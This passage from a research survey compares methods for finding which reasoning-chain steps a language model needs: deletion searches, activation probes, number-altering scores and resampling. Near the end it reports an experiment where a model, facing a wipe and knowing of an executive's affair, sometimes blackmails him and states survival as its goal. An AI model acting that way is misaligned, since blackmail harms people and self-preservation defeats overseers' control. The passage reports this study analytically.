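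Five new answers would be too few, since a core that leads to the correct answer 60% of the time would again pass a third of the time. With 100 new answers, such a core would get about 60 right, with a standard error of √(0.6 · 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so it would almost never reach 80. The check would add only about 3% to the 2,975 answers already sampled in a search of 595 tests.

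If a core fails the check, the experimenter should report the failure, because omitting it would make the method look more reliable than it is. The experimenter can also restore deleted steps, starting with the most recently deleted, until a selection passes. But each test is another chance to pass by luck, so the selection that finally passes should be checked again on new answers.

A stricter test during the search also helps. If the rule requires 16 correct answers out of 20, a selection that gives the correct answer 60% of the time passes only 5% of the time, but each test takes four times as much computation. Chowdhury and Manocha's results are consistent with this. When the search required only the same answer, 88% of the final cores in this comparison preserved it. With the distribution criterion, 91% did at a tolerance of 0.10 and 93% at 0.05, though those cores were also longer,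 which may account for some of the improvement.

Fresh samples for the core show only whether it is sufficient. To confirm that it is irreducible, the experimenter has to retest the deletion of each step, which for a core of ten steps means ten more checks of 100 answers each. Bassan, Huang and Katz say it is an open problem how to guarantee minimality when one can only estimate how well a selection does, and how much error such a guarantee can tolerate.

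## Experimental results: how much can be deleted and where importance shows

In the long chains that reasoning models write, greedy deletion usually leaves between a fifth and a third of the steps it searches. In shorter chains it leaves about half. These shares depend heavily on how the experimenters split the chain into steps, which problems they kept and how the model had to answer.

### Core sizes in long chains

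Nikankin and colleagues ran their three searches on chains from five models: GPT-OSS-20B, three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and Olmo-3-7B-Think. They tried steps in order of influence in one search, in an order chosen by Gemini-2.5-Pro in another, and in random order in the third. The table gives the average core size as a percentage of the sufficient prefix.

| Model | HARP: influence | HARP: random | HARP: Gemini | MATH-500: influence | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: Gemini |
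|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

The paper describes the influence-based search as "consistently" finding the smallest cores, but on HARP the random search found smaller ones for Olmo-3. That exception may be a reporting error, because an appendix lists the Olmo-3 core on HARP as 20.1% of the prefix instead of 26.3%. With the lower figure, the influence-based search would have the smallest cores in all ten comparisons.

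Its advantage is small either way. In the nine settings where it does better, its cores are 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points smaller, or roughly one or two steps in a prefix of 43 to 63. A search that uses no information about the steps therefore finds most of the removable material, so the large removable share does not depend on a well-chosen deletion order.

Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in all ten settings, by 5 to 12 points. Nikankin and colleagues take the gap between Gemini and the influence-based search as a sign that activations identify important steps more precisely than text does. They do not explain why Gemini also did worse than random order, which uses neither activations nor text. In the first stage, Gemini may have discarded steps the model needed, which would leave large "cores" that do not lead to the answer. Counting how many of Gemini's cores are sufficient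 would show whether this happened. A ranking can also do worse than random order if it tends to put a step that could replace several others early in the order.

The cores are an even smaller share of the whole chain, because the prefix covers only part of it. Multiplying the averages gives cores of about 7% to 19% of all sentences, or roughly 10 to 17 sentences from chains that average 68 to 191. Individual chains vary widely, with a standard deviation of 11 to 18 percentage points in the core's share of the prefix.

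The sentences in the cores are not always the ones a reader would pick. In a random sample from GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the steps labelled important include "So remainder 3." and a line that expands an equation, but also "Let's compute vectors." The steps labelled removable include "Let's analyze." but also a bound on x worked out to three decimal places. Some of these labels may be accidents of sampling. A selection has to be attainable as well as sufficient, so "Let's compute vectors." may also have stayed because the text read too unnaturally without it.

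### Removable shares in short chains

Chowdhury and Manocha covered more kinds of problem, with much shorter reasoning chains. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in two sizes, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 on four mathematics benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (expert science questions) and StrategyQA (everyday questions that need several facts). Averaging their results over the four models gives the following figures.

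| Benchmark | Steps per chain | Share removable | Core gives the full-chain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.2 | 56% | 93% |
| StrategyQA | 7.7 | 55% | 92% |
| MATH-500 | 13.0 | 47% | 87% |
| AMC 2023 | 10.3 | 46% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8.2 | 42% | 81% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.8 | 40% | 82% |

On average, 46% of steps can be removed, and the core preserves the answer in 86% of cases. The search rule implies 100%, and neither the main text nor the appendices explain the shortfall.

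The pattern of failures is consistent with answers that vary from run to run. When Chowdhury and Manocha sorted problems by difficulty, retention fell from 91% on easy problems to 82% on medium and 69% on hard ones. A model is usually less certain of its answer to a hard problem, so a deletion is more likely to pass the test once and fail when the test is repeated. The removable share also fell, from 58% to 46% to 34%. If we count the failed cores as removing nothing, and assume they were about as short as the others, the share for hard problems drops to about 23%.

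On every benchmark, GPT-5 had the highest removable share and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the lowest, averaging 54% and 42% across the six benchmarks. GPT-5 also wrote slightly longer chains, so part of the difference may come from extra explanation. But a stronger model can also fill larger gaps in a chain by itself, and Chowdhury and Manocha did not exclude problems that a model solves without any chain. The removable share therefore reflects both how much of the text repeats itself and how little the model needed the text.

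They also found that leave-one-out necessity is concentrated in a few steps. On average, the top step accounts for 29% of the total, the top three for 65% and the top five for 82%. In a chain of ten steps with equal scores, the top three would account for 30%. Part of this concentration may come from redundancy, since duplicated steps score close to zero. For example, a chain that states nine facts twice and one fact once would seem to depend on a single step.

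### Greedy against random deletion

In Chowdhury and Manocha's results, random deletion preserved the answer far less often than greedy deletion at the same nominal budget, which suggests that chains don't tolerate heavy deletion simply because they are long. The gap varies with the benchmark. The figures below show how often the answer stayed the same.

| Benchmark | Random, 40% deleted | Greedy, 40% | Random, 50% deleted | Greedy, 50% |
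|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68% | 92% | 59% | 88% |
| StrategyQA | 64% | 89% | 55% | 84% |
| MATH-500 | 49% | 81% | 38% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45% | 75% | 35% | 68% |

It matters which steps are deleted, not just how many. The effect is largest on MATH-500, where the gap at 50% is 36 points.

The random columns need a baseline that the paper does not give, which is how often the model returns the same answer with no steps at all. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match its earlier answer about half the time. Deleting half the steps at random left a match in 55% of cases. On GPQA-Diamond, which has four options, guessing would match 25% of the time, and random deletion gave 35%. A randomly chosen half of the chain may therefore have helped little on these two benchmarks. It may even have lowered the match rate, if the broken argument led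 the model away from an answer it would have given with no steps.

### Cutting, prompting and stricter criteria

The size of a step changes the result even when the text stays the same. Chowdhury and Manocha segmented their chains in three ways and repeated the search:

| Unit | Units per chain | Share removable | Units in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 5.1 | 33% | 3.4 |
| Numbered step | 9.7 | 46% | 5.2 |
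| Sentence | 12.8 | 51% | 6.3 |

(The last column is the unit count multiplied by the share that stayed.) A large unit can be deleted only if nothing in it is necessary. If one paragraph of the bike chain contains both the equation 16w = 400 and a remark about double-checking, the remark stays because the equation does. Sentence-level deletion can remove the remark and keep the equation.

The prompt also affects how much can be removed. When asked to be concise, the models wrote 6.4 steps instead of 9.8, and the removable share fell from 46% to 32%. The cores shrank less, from about 5.3 steps to 4.4, so most of the reduction came from removable steps. When the models first had to write a plan, the chains grew to 10.6 steps, of which 43% were removable.

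Under the stricter distribution criterion, the removable share was 39% or 34%, depending on the tolerance. Across all these variations, the share ranged from 32% to 51%, so some redundancy exists under every definition, but no single percentage describes it.

### Cores in the hands of other models

Chowdhury and Manocha also gave each core to models that had not written the chain. These models reached the required answer in 85% of cases with the core, 88% with the full chain and 64% with a random selection of the same length as the core. Even the full chain scores below 100%, so the required answer must be the one given by the model that wrote the chain, and other models may disagree with it.

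This result makes it unlikely that cores work through a private code between a model and its own text, since other models can mostly use the steps that one model needs. The readers may have solved some problems unaided, but they could also have done so when given randomly selected steps, so the 21-point advantage comes from the choice of steps. However, the full table of transfers covers Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, neither of which is in the paper's list of tested models, so it is unclear how their cores relate to the main results.

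The cores also differ from the removed steps in the network's internal activations. Chowdhury and Manocha averaged the final-layer activations over all the steps in a selection and trained a linear classifier to tell correct chains from incorrect ones. In one comparison, the classifier was right 67% of the time on full chains, 78% on cores and 55% on removed steps. They did not test it on random selections of the same length, so the gain on cores could partly come from leaving out any large block of text. But the near-chance score on removed steps suggests that the discarded text contains little information about whether the answer is right.

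### Three shares that measure different things

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, report much higher redundancy, between 61% and 93%. They tested four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and cut steps only from the end of a chain. For each of 1,880 correct chains, they found the shortest opening stretch from which the model gave the correct answer and counted everything after it as redundant. The median stretch was one step in six of the eight model-benchmark pairs.

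All three papers include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems from MATH-500, which makes it possible to set their figures side by side:

| | Zhai and colleagues | Chowdhury and Manocha | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per chain | 32.4 | 12.3 | 86.7 |
| What the search may delete | steps at the end | any step | any step of the prefix but the last |
| Required answer | the true one | the full chain's | the true one, four times in five |
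| Problems that need no chain | included | included | excluded |
| Share removable | 61% of the chain | 41% of the chain | 77% of the prefix |
| Steps left | 5 (median) | 7.3 (mean) | about 11 (mean) |

The deletable share ranges from 41% to 77%, although the model and problem set are the same. The number of steps left varies less in absolute terms, from about 5 to about 11, even though the units differ. Padding a chain raises the percentage but need not change the core, which is one reason to report the core's size in steps or tokens alongside any percentage.

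The 46% figure is therefore not comparable with the 69% to 82% that Nikankin and colleagues leave out of their cores. Their prefix no longer contains shortcut steps or anything written after the model could answer. Those are among the easiest steps to delete, so removing them beforehand lowers the removable share. Excluding problems that need no chain should lower it too. Their finer segmentation raises the share, as does a test with five sampled answers, which tends to let some bad deletions pass. Converting one figure into the other would require running both searches on the same chains.

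The gap between two of the papers' results on GSM8K is harder to attribute to definitions. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zhai and colleagues found that the opening step alone was sufficient in at least half of the correct chains, while Chowdhury and Manocha report cores that average 4.4 steps, from which supposedly no single step can be removed. A greedy search can miss a one-step core, but it would probably not do so this often on nine-step chains.

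The opening step of a chain usually restates the problem. If the model can answer correctly from that step alone, it can probably answer with no chain at all, either by solving the problem internally or by working it out in its reply. Zhai and colleagues end the reasoning phase with a special marker and then ask for a final answer. Many reasoning models write a short solution at that point, so they can redo the deleted work if the prompt leaves room for it. The rule is also lenient because it takes the first stretch of the chain that produces a correct answer. With a 32-step chain, the model has up to 32 chances to be right, and a correct answer counts even if the model gets it wrong after the next step is added.

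Zhai and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer from the same opening stretches of each chain. Redundancy then fell to between 31% and 60%, with the figure for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500 dropping from 91% to 31%. They suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 is better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini and solves the problem itself. In that case, most of the 91% reflects Qwen3's own ability, and only about a third of the chain comes after the point where a weaker model can answer from the text.

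Difficulty has the same effect here as in the shorter chains. From the easiest to the hardest of MATH-500's five levels, redundancy fell from 73% to 46% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B. The stretch of reasoning the DeepSeek model needed grew from an average of 4.5 steps to 32.3.

### Predicting importance from activations

Deletion searches are slow, so it would be useful to recognise an important step without running one. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to do this. They averaged each step's activations over its tokens, kept all the layers, and trained a network with 128 hidden units to tell steps in the core from steps that the first stage of the search had dropped. The examples were split evenly between the two kinds, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

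| What the classifier or judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations of the step, computed with everything before it | 80–84% |
| Activations of the step processed alone | 57–76% |
| Text of the step, judged by Gemini-2.5-Pro | at most about 60% |
| Text of the step and the whole chain, judged by Gemini-2.5-Pro | at most about 60% |

Without context, accuracy dropped by 8 to 25 points, a wider range than the 10 to 20 reported in the paper's text. An equation may be new in one chain and a repetition in another, and you cannot tell which from its wording alone. A step's activations cannot contain information about later steps, so a good part of a step's importance is predictable when the model writes it.

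Some of the measured accuracy may come from how Nikankin and colleagues split the data. They assigned single steps, not whole chains, to the training and test sets, so steps from the same chain can appear in both. A probe that learned that one sentence is important may do better on a near-copy of it from the same chain. They also report the best test accuracy over 30 rounds of training, which favours rounds that scored well by chance. Splitting by problem and choosing the round on separate data would remove both effects. The probe's lead over its context-free version is too large to come from choosing the best round, since both versions had the same benefit.

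### A control with random-order labels

This experiment may be circular, because the labels come from a search that ranks steps by gradients, which depend on the same internal state the probe uses to predict the labels. The probe might have learned to reproduce the ranking instead of recognising removable steps. Nikankin and colleagues therefore trained probes on labels from the random-order search, which uses no gradients. Accuracy was 80% to 83% on HARP and 75% to 80% on MATH-500. With randomly assigned labels, it was 50%, the level expected by chance.

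The control answers the objection about gradients and also gives evidence about how much a core depends on deletion order. A probe has no information about the random order in which the search tried the steps. If a step survives in half of all orders, any prediction about it is right only half the time. For probes to be right about 80% of the time, most labelled steps must survive either in most orders or in few. Order does change the core, as the theory predicts, but apparently not enough to make the labels arbitrary. This inference is only as reliable as the split between training and test steps. Running the random search several times on each chain and comparing the cores would test it directly.

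The paper does not specify which deleted steps were labeled "removable" in the random-order control. That label normally comes from the first stage of the search, which the random-order search lacks. If all the deleted steps received it, the control includes the middle group that the main experiment leaves out, and its high accuracy would be more impressive.

### Whose knowledge the probes read

Nikankin and colleagues fed reasoning chains written by one model into another and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict which steps the first model needed. These probes were as accurate as those trained on the first model's activations, and the two kinds of probe agreed on most steps. These cross-model results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, that reasoning models know what is important.

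A probe can predict the labels from the activations of any capable model that reads the chain, so the signal is not specific to the model that wrote it. Even a network with random weights gave above-chance results, which shows that some of the signal lies in simple properties of the text. A regression on surface features such as a step's position, length, count of numbers and similarity to earlier steps also predicted importance better than chance, but much less well than the probe.

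Different models do not seem to encode importance in the same format. Nikankin and colleagues learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and applied the second model's probe to the result. Accuracy was 65% to 70% within the DeepSeek family, but 50% to 55%, hardly better than guessing, when GPT-OSS-20B was the target. The mapped activations closely matched the target model's, but the map may still have lost the small part that the probe uses.

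Nikankin and colleagues could not determine what the probes respond to. They used the logit lens to translate the weights of a simple linear probe into the vocabulary items they most resemble, and got unrelated word fragments. No single layer or token position was enough to match the full probe. The probe can therefore help find important steps, but it does not yet explain what makes them important.

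### What a reader can tell from the text

The Gemini judge's weak results do not show that the text lacks the information. Activations are computed from the text, so whatever they contain about a step's importance follows from the text and the network's weights. The probes also had the large advantage of training on thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini received only a written definition and no examples. That definition is based on whether, without the step, every later sentence would keep its logical support and the answer would still be reachable. The labels instead depend on whether one particular model can still answer when many steps are gone at once, so a logically essential step can still be removable if the model can redo it internally.

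Nikankin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training ModernBERT, a smaller language model, on the same labels. It did better with the preceding context than without it, but was less accurate than the probes. This shows that training on text alone helps and that the reasoning models' activations are a more convenient starting point. A large model trained on the labels might match the probes.

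People do no better than Gemini on a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with university degrees to predict the effect of deleting a sentence from a reasoning chain. The chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 easy GSM8K problems. For each target sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model regenerate the target with deterministic decoding. Another language model scored how similar the new sentence was to the original, and the researchers counted only clear cases.

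Each of the 50 questions showed four earlier sentences, of which exactly one changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw how the changed sentence began. They chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A technical background did not help, and neither did spending longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their choice was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is not a possible share of 25 questions.)

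The examples show why the task was so hard. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model's next sentence began with a question about what to find first. The earlier sentence that restates the sprint length is the natural choice, but the model can do without it because the problem also gives the length.

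In another question, the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the correct choice is the chain's opening, "Okay, let's see." Without that opening, the model stated the total cost instead of checking. Most participants instead picked the line that calculates the price of a discounted glass.

In both cases, the deletion changed how the text continued without removing any fact. When two continuations are almost equally likely, a small edit can change which one deterministic decoding selects. Levy and colleagues did not measure how often a harmless rewording of the same sentence would also have changed the target. Without that comparison, it is hard to distinguish real dependence on the sentence from general sensitivity to edits.

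Participants scored 38% on chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on those from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that participants were following a rule that tends to fail on those chains, probably that a sentence depends on whatever supplied its content. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text should not be taken at face value. Their data support distrusting readers' intuitions about which sentence led to which, but don't show that people would fail to identify the steps an answer needs, because the test did not cover the answer.

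### Checking a deletion test against known answers

The labels in all these studies cannot be checked, because nobody knows independently which steps a model needed. One solution is to add steps that are unnecessary by design. Lee and Yu (2026) did this in *Valid ≠ Necessary*. Their benchmark, RIV-GSM8K, contains 7,473 solutions to school mathematics problems with more than 20,000 planted steps of five types: exact duplicates, paraphrases, single steps split into many tiny ones, circular arguments and irrelevant but true remarks. GPT-4o wrote all the planted steps except the duplicates, under the condition that none of them advance the solution. In a manual check of 30 examples per type, all the circular steps met the requirements, as did 29 of the irrelevant ones and 26 of the split ones.

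Lee and Yu used the benchmark to test automatic evaluators, which score steps without deleting anything. Evaluators trained to spot errors mostly kept the planted steps, because those steps are true. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, kept 84% of the duplicates and 90% of the irrelevant remarks. Lee and Yu's own measure, CAID, flags steps that resemble the previous one, stray from the question, are wordy or barely change the meaning of the preceding text. It kept none of the duplicates and 16% of the irrelevant remarks. However, it also kept only 48% to 58% of the original steps, so part of its success comes from flagging so many steps overall. It marked nearly all of the flagged originals for merging with a neighbouring step instead of deletion.

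The same benchmark could test a deletion search. The expanded solution contains all the original steps, so if the model answers correctly from those alone, all the planted steps can be removed together. A planted step that remains in the core then indicates that the search stopped too early or that the sufficiency test failed by chance. Irrelevant and circular steps suit this test best. If the planted step is a duplicate or paraphrase, the search may just as correctly keep it and delete the original, so the experimenter should count an error only if both remain.

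The search can also make the opposite error and delete a step the model needed. To detect this, the experimenter has to plant a step that is certainly necessary, because a model may be able to solve a school problem without the original steps. In the bike problem, the experimenter could remove the aunt's 35 dollars from the question and mention the amount only once, in the chain, before any total. If no later step contains a result that depends on the amount, the model can only guess the answer once that step is gone. A search that drops the step and still reports a sufficient core has made a mistake, and repeating the test with many different amounts would give the search's rate of this kind of error.

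Lee and Yu tested how shortening chains of thought affects answers, using chains that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for GSM8K. The model scored 82.0% with full chains and 66.7% with a random half of the steps deleted. With their own procedure, which removes some steps and has a language model condense others, it scored 81.1% using 31% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points when they deleted the steps that seemed to make little progress instead of merging them, so steps that add almost no new meaning by this measure still contributed to the answers.

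## Altering or resampling a step instead of deleting it

Instead of deleting a step, researchers can replace it, or cut the chain there and let the model continue. These tests often give a different result from deletion for the same step, because each compares the original chain with a different alternative.

### Four alternatives to one step

The short bike chain that states the remaining amount twice shows the differences:

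- A: 50 + 35 + 15 = 100
- B: 500 − 100 = 400
- C: So he still needs 400 dollars.

To find out what B contributes, an experimenter can delete it, so that the text goes straight from A to C. They can also put a mistake in B ("500 − 100 = 390"), reword it ("Taking the gifts off the price leaves 400"), or discard both B and C and let the model continue from A.

Deleting a step only removes information. Inserting a mistake into the step adds false information, so the model now reads 390 in one line and 400 in the next. If the answer changes, the model took the step into account, but it may not have needed it, since a false statement can mislead a model that would have reached the same answer without the step. Rewording the step tests only whether its exact phrasing matters. All three edits leave C in place. If the model instead continues from A, C is removed along with the step being tested, and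 the model may write both again.

### The case for deletion

Nikankin and colleagues found that disturbing one step rarely changed the answer, so they needed a method that works on many steps at once. They chose deletion because replacing steps introduces a confounder. If the answer changes, the cause may be the new text rather than the loss of the old text. Writing replacements that stay consistent across many steps also takes a capable model.

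In the bike chain, if the total in A is changed to 110 but B and C still use 400, the chain contradicts itself, and that contradiction may cause a wrong answer. Changing B and C to 390 fixes this, but the chain then no longer fits the question, and 390 dollars at 16 dollars a week is not a whole number of weeks.

Deletion can also confound the test, because removing a step can change the meaning of the sentences around it, as in the earlier chain with a digression. The attainability threshold does not catch every such case. But deletion requires no new text, so two laboratories that delete the same steps will test the same chain.

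### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat each sentence as a step and test it by shifting every number in it up or down by a random amount of 1, 2 or 3. If a step contains no numbers, they drop it. The model receives the question, the steps before the one under test (the context) and the step itself, and must answer immediately, without the later steps.

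The required answer y* is the one the model gives after its full chain. With s for the original step and s′ for the altered one, the two effects are

necessity = P(y* | context, s) − P(y* | context, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | altered context, s) − P(y* | altered context, s′)

and the True-Thinking Score is

TTS(s) = ½ · ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| ).

The numbers in the altered context are also shifted. Zhao and colleagues use absolute values because they want to know whether the model follows a step, even one that leads it away from its final answer.

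The probabilities in this example, which uses step C of the bike chain, are again invented. With A and B intact, the model gives the answer 25 a probability of 0.90 if the amount in C is 400 dollars and 0.70 if it is changed to 403, because B still contains the right amount. The necessity is therefore 0.20. When the numbers in A and B are altered, the probability is 0.60 with the original C and 0.05 with the altered one, so the sufficiency is 0.55. The score is the average of the two, 0.375. Deleting C from the intact chain lowered the probability by only 0.02. Altering the context reveals the contribution of a step that repeats an earlier one, which leave-one-out deletion misses.

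Steps that score 0.005 or less count as "decorative". In the paper's 2026 revision, they make up nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B writes on MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn. The share is about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these decorative steps are calculations. High scores are rare. On AIME, only 6.4% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B score above 0.3, and 2.3% score above 0.7.

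A step can score low even when the model uses it, because the answer may be forced too early. A model that cannot do the subtraction and the division together will rarely answer 25 after step A alone, whether the total reads 100 or 102. Step A then scores close to zero, even if the model later uses the total when it writes step B. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, which this limitation would produce.

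Altering the context may also leave the answer intact. In one of their examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the context is altered too. But they alter only numbers in the context, which already ends in "cot x", an expression with no numbers. The model can therefore copy its answer from the altered context, so the example does not show that it would ignore the check if it needed it.

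### Pruning and steering with the score

To test whether the score identifies steps that do little, Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH, removed some of them, and gave the shortened chains back to the model. Accuracy mostly held when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and dropped somewhat when they removed the lowest-scoring 70%. It fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps first. The ranking clearly helps identify which steps can be removed, although random deletion would have been a better baseline than deleting the highest-scoring steps.

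They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its MATH chains with half the steps removed. On new MATH problems, accuracy stayed at 88% while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The new length is about 67% of the original, a reduction of one third, though the paper calls it a 66% reduction. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell from 349 to 279 tokens.

Another experiment compares the score directly with deletion. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activations of steps with a score of zero from those of high-scoring steps. They added the difference to the activations of altered steps that the model had ignored, to see whether it would now follow the mistake. On AMC problems, the answer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became wrong in 55.0% of cases. When they instead chose the steps to average by how much deleting them lowered the model's confidence, the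 figure was 1.5%, less than the 4.0% from adding a random direction.

This suggests that altering numbers is better than deletion at finding the steps the model actively reads. However, the test measures the model's reaction to altered numbers, so it favours a direction derived from them. The result was also weaker for a Llama model, where that direction reached 17.6% and the deletion-based direction 10.5%. Increasing attention to the step did better than both, at 24.8%.

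### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues let the model write new text after the change. For a chain S with the correct answer y, they replace step t with a different step and generate a new continuation, which gives the chain S′. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(answer after S′ is not y | answer after S is y),

and the probability of necessity and sufficiency is

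PNS = P(answer after S is y, and answer after S′ is not y).

The second definition refers to what would happen with both chains on the same occasion, while any real run uses only one of them. Yu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that S always leads to y. The first condition is then certain, and

PNS = 1 − P(y after S′).

They also derive a version for chains that sometimes fail. It assumes that replacing a correct step with an incorrect one never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Every success with S′ is then also a success with S, so the remaining successes with S are the cases in which only S works:

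PNS = P(y after S) − P(y after S′).

If the original chain succeeds 90% of the time and the altered one 30%, this formula gives 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3) and the simpler one gives 0.7 (1 − 0.3). The published procedure uses the simpler formula after the original chain succeeds once, so it overstates how necessary steps are in unreliable chains.

To estimate the score, the software goes through the chain in order. For each step, a model writes an alternative and several continuations, which must not repeat the meaning of the original step or of the steps after it. Another model judges whether each continuation is coherent and logical and whether its answer is right. The score is 1 minus the average verdict, and the software keeps the step if the score is above a threshold.

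A continuation that avoids the subtraction in step B might instead count up Chandler's money, which reaches 260 dollars after 10 weeks, 420 after 20 and 500 after 25. If seven out of ten such continuations succeed, B scores 0.3.

The definition of necessity requires an incorrect or corrupted replacement step, but the prompts only require one with a different meaning, which can still be correct. The estimate therefore shows how badly the model does when it has to reason in a different way, and gives little information about how it does after a mistake.

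Yu and colleagues used the scores to prune chains from several models:

| Model and problems | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, GSM8K | 8.1 | 2.0 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, AIME | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 | 50.3 | 11.0 | 87.6% | 94.3% |
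| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 157.8 | 68.3 | 79.2% | 92.6% |

The reductions are large for easy problems and for reasoning models, and almost nil for Qwen-2.5-72B on AIME. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. The procedure prunes only chains that already give the correct answer, so deletion cannot explain why some problems went from wrong to right. Perhaps the models attempted those problems again. In the last two rows, the alternatives came from another model, with Qwen-2.5-72B writing them for QwQ's chains and DeepSeek-V3 for DeepSeek-R1's. A step's score there reflects how well that second model performs without the step.

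Yu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,229 chains pruned in this way. The model then scored 78.2% on MATH-500 with 33.1 steps per problem, compared with 76.4% and 77.2 steps before training. Training on the same chains without pruning gave 81.6% with 54.7 steps, so pruning shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues object that this measure leaves the earlier steps intact, so it corresponds to only half of their own score. They are right about steps that repeat earlier text. When later text repeats the step, though, the rule against restating the old content has a similar effect to altering the context, because it keeps the duplicate from reappearing.

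### Edits the model would not have made

A capable model would not normally write a line such as "502 − 101 = 397". *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls such a change off-policy. A change is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text after the same opening. To make an on-policy change, the experimenter uses a form of resampling: they cut the chain, sample many next sentences from the model, and pick one with the desired meaning.

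Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in a fictional scenario. The model acts as a company's email assistant, and the emails show that the company will wipe it that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some reasoning chains end with the model blackmailing the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or proposed an alternative, and measured how often the model still blackmailed the executive. They ran the same test for whistleblowing.

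Off-policy sentences, which were written by hand or taken from another model or from the same model in another context, mostly had effects near zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour entirely. Some off-policy sentences had no visible influence on the text that immediately followed. In the table, a "plan shift" means that the model changed direction within about 128 characters. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

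| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The order changes on mathematics, where handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect and to shift the plan. Resampled sentences had no effect almost a third of the time, but they had the highest average on a separate 0-to-5 scale of effect size, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

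Most deletion studies use mathematics, so the findings from the blackmail scenario do not necessarily discredit altered steps in those studies. Even in that scenario, the resampled sentences may have worked better partly because they were more specific, and not only because they were on-policy. For example, the resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan the model has just described, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. A fair comparison would use handwritten sentences that address the same plan.

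### Resilience

When an experimenter resamples from a step onwards, the model may simply write the removed content again, which makes that content seem unimportant.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times they have to remove it before its content stops reappearing. They cut the chain at the sentence, generate a new continuation and find the sentence in it closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut again at that sentence and generate another continuation.

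They then measure the sentence's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final decisions when the sentence is present and those in continuations where its content never returns. When continuations in which the content returned were also counted, all categories of sentence in the blackmail scenario seemed about equally important. After those were excluded, sentences that formulate a plan had larger effects, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had effects of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those statements were also the least resilient, disappearing after one to four rounds.

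The restriction introduces its own bias because it selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A continuation that never mentions threatening the executive will seldom end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed, so part of the large effect of planning sentences comes from the selection. The small effect of self-preservation statements is more informative because the same selection could have made it larger.

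### Importance as advantage

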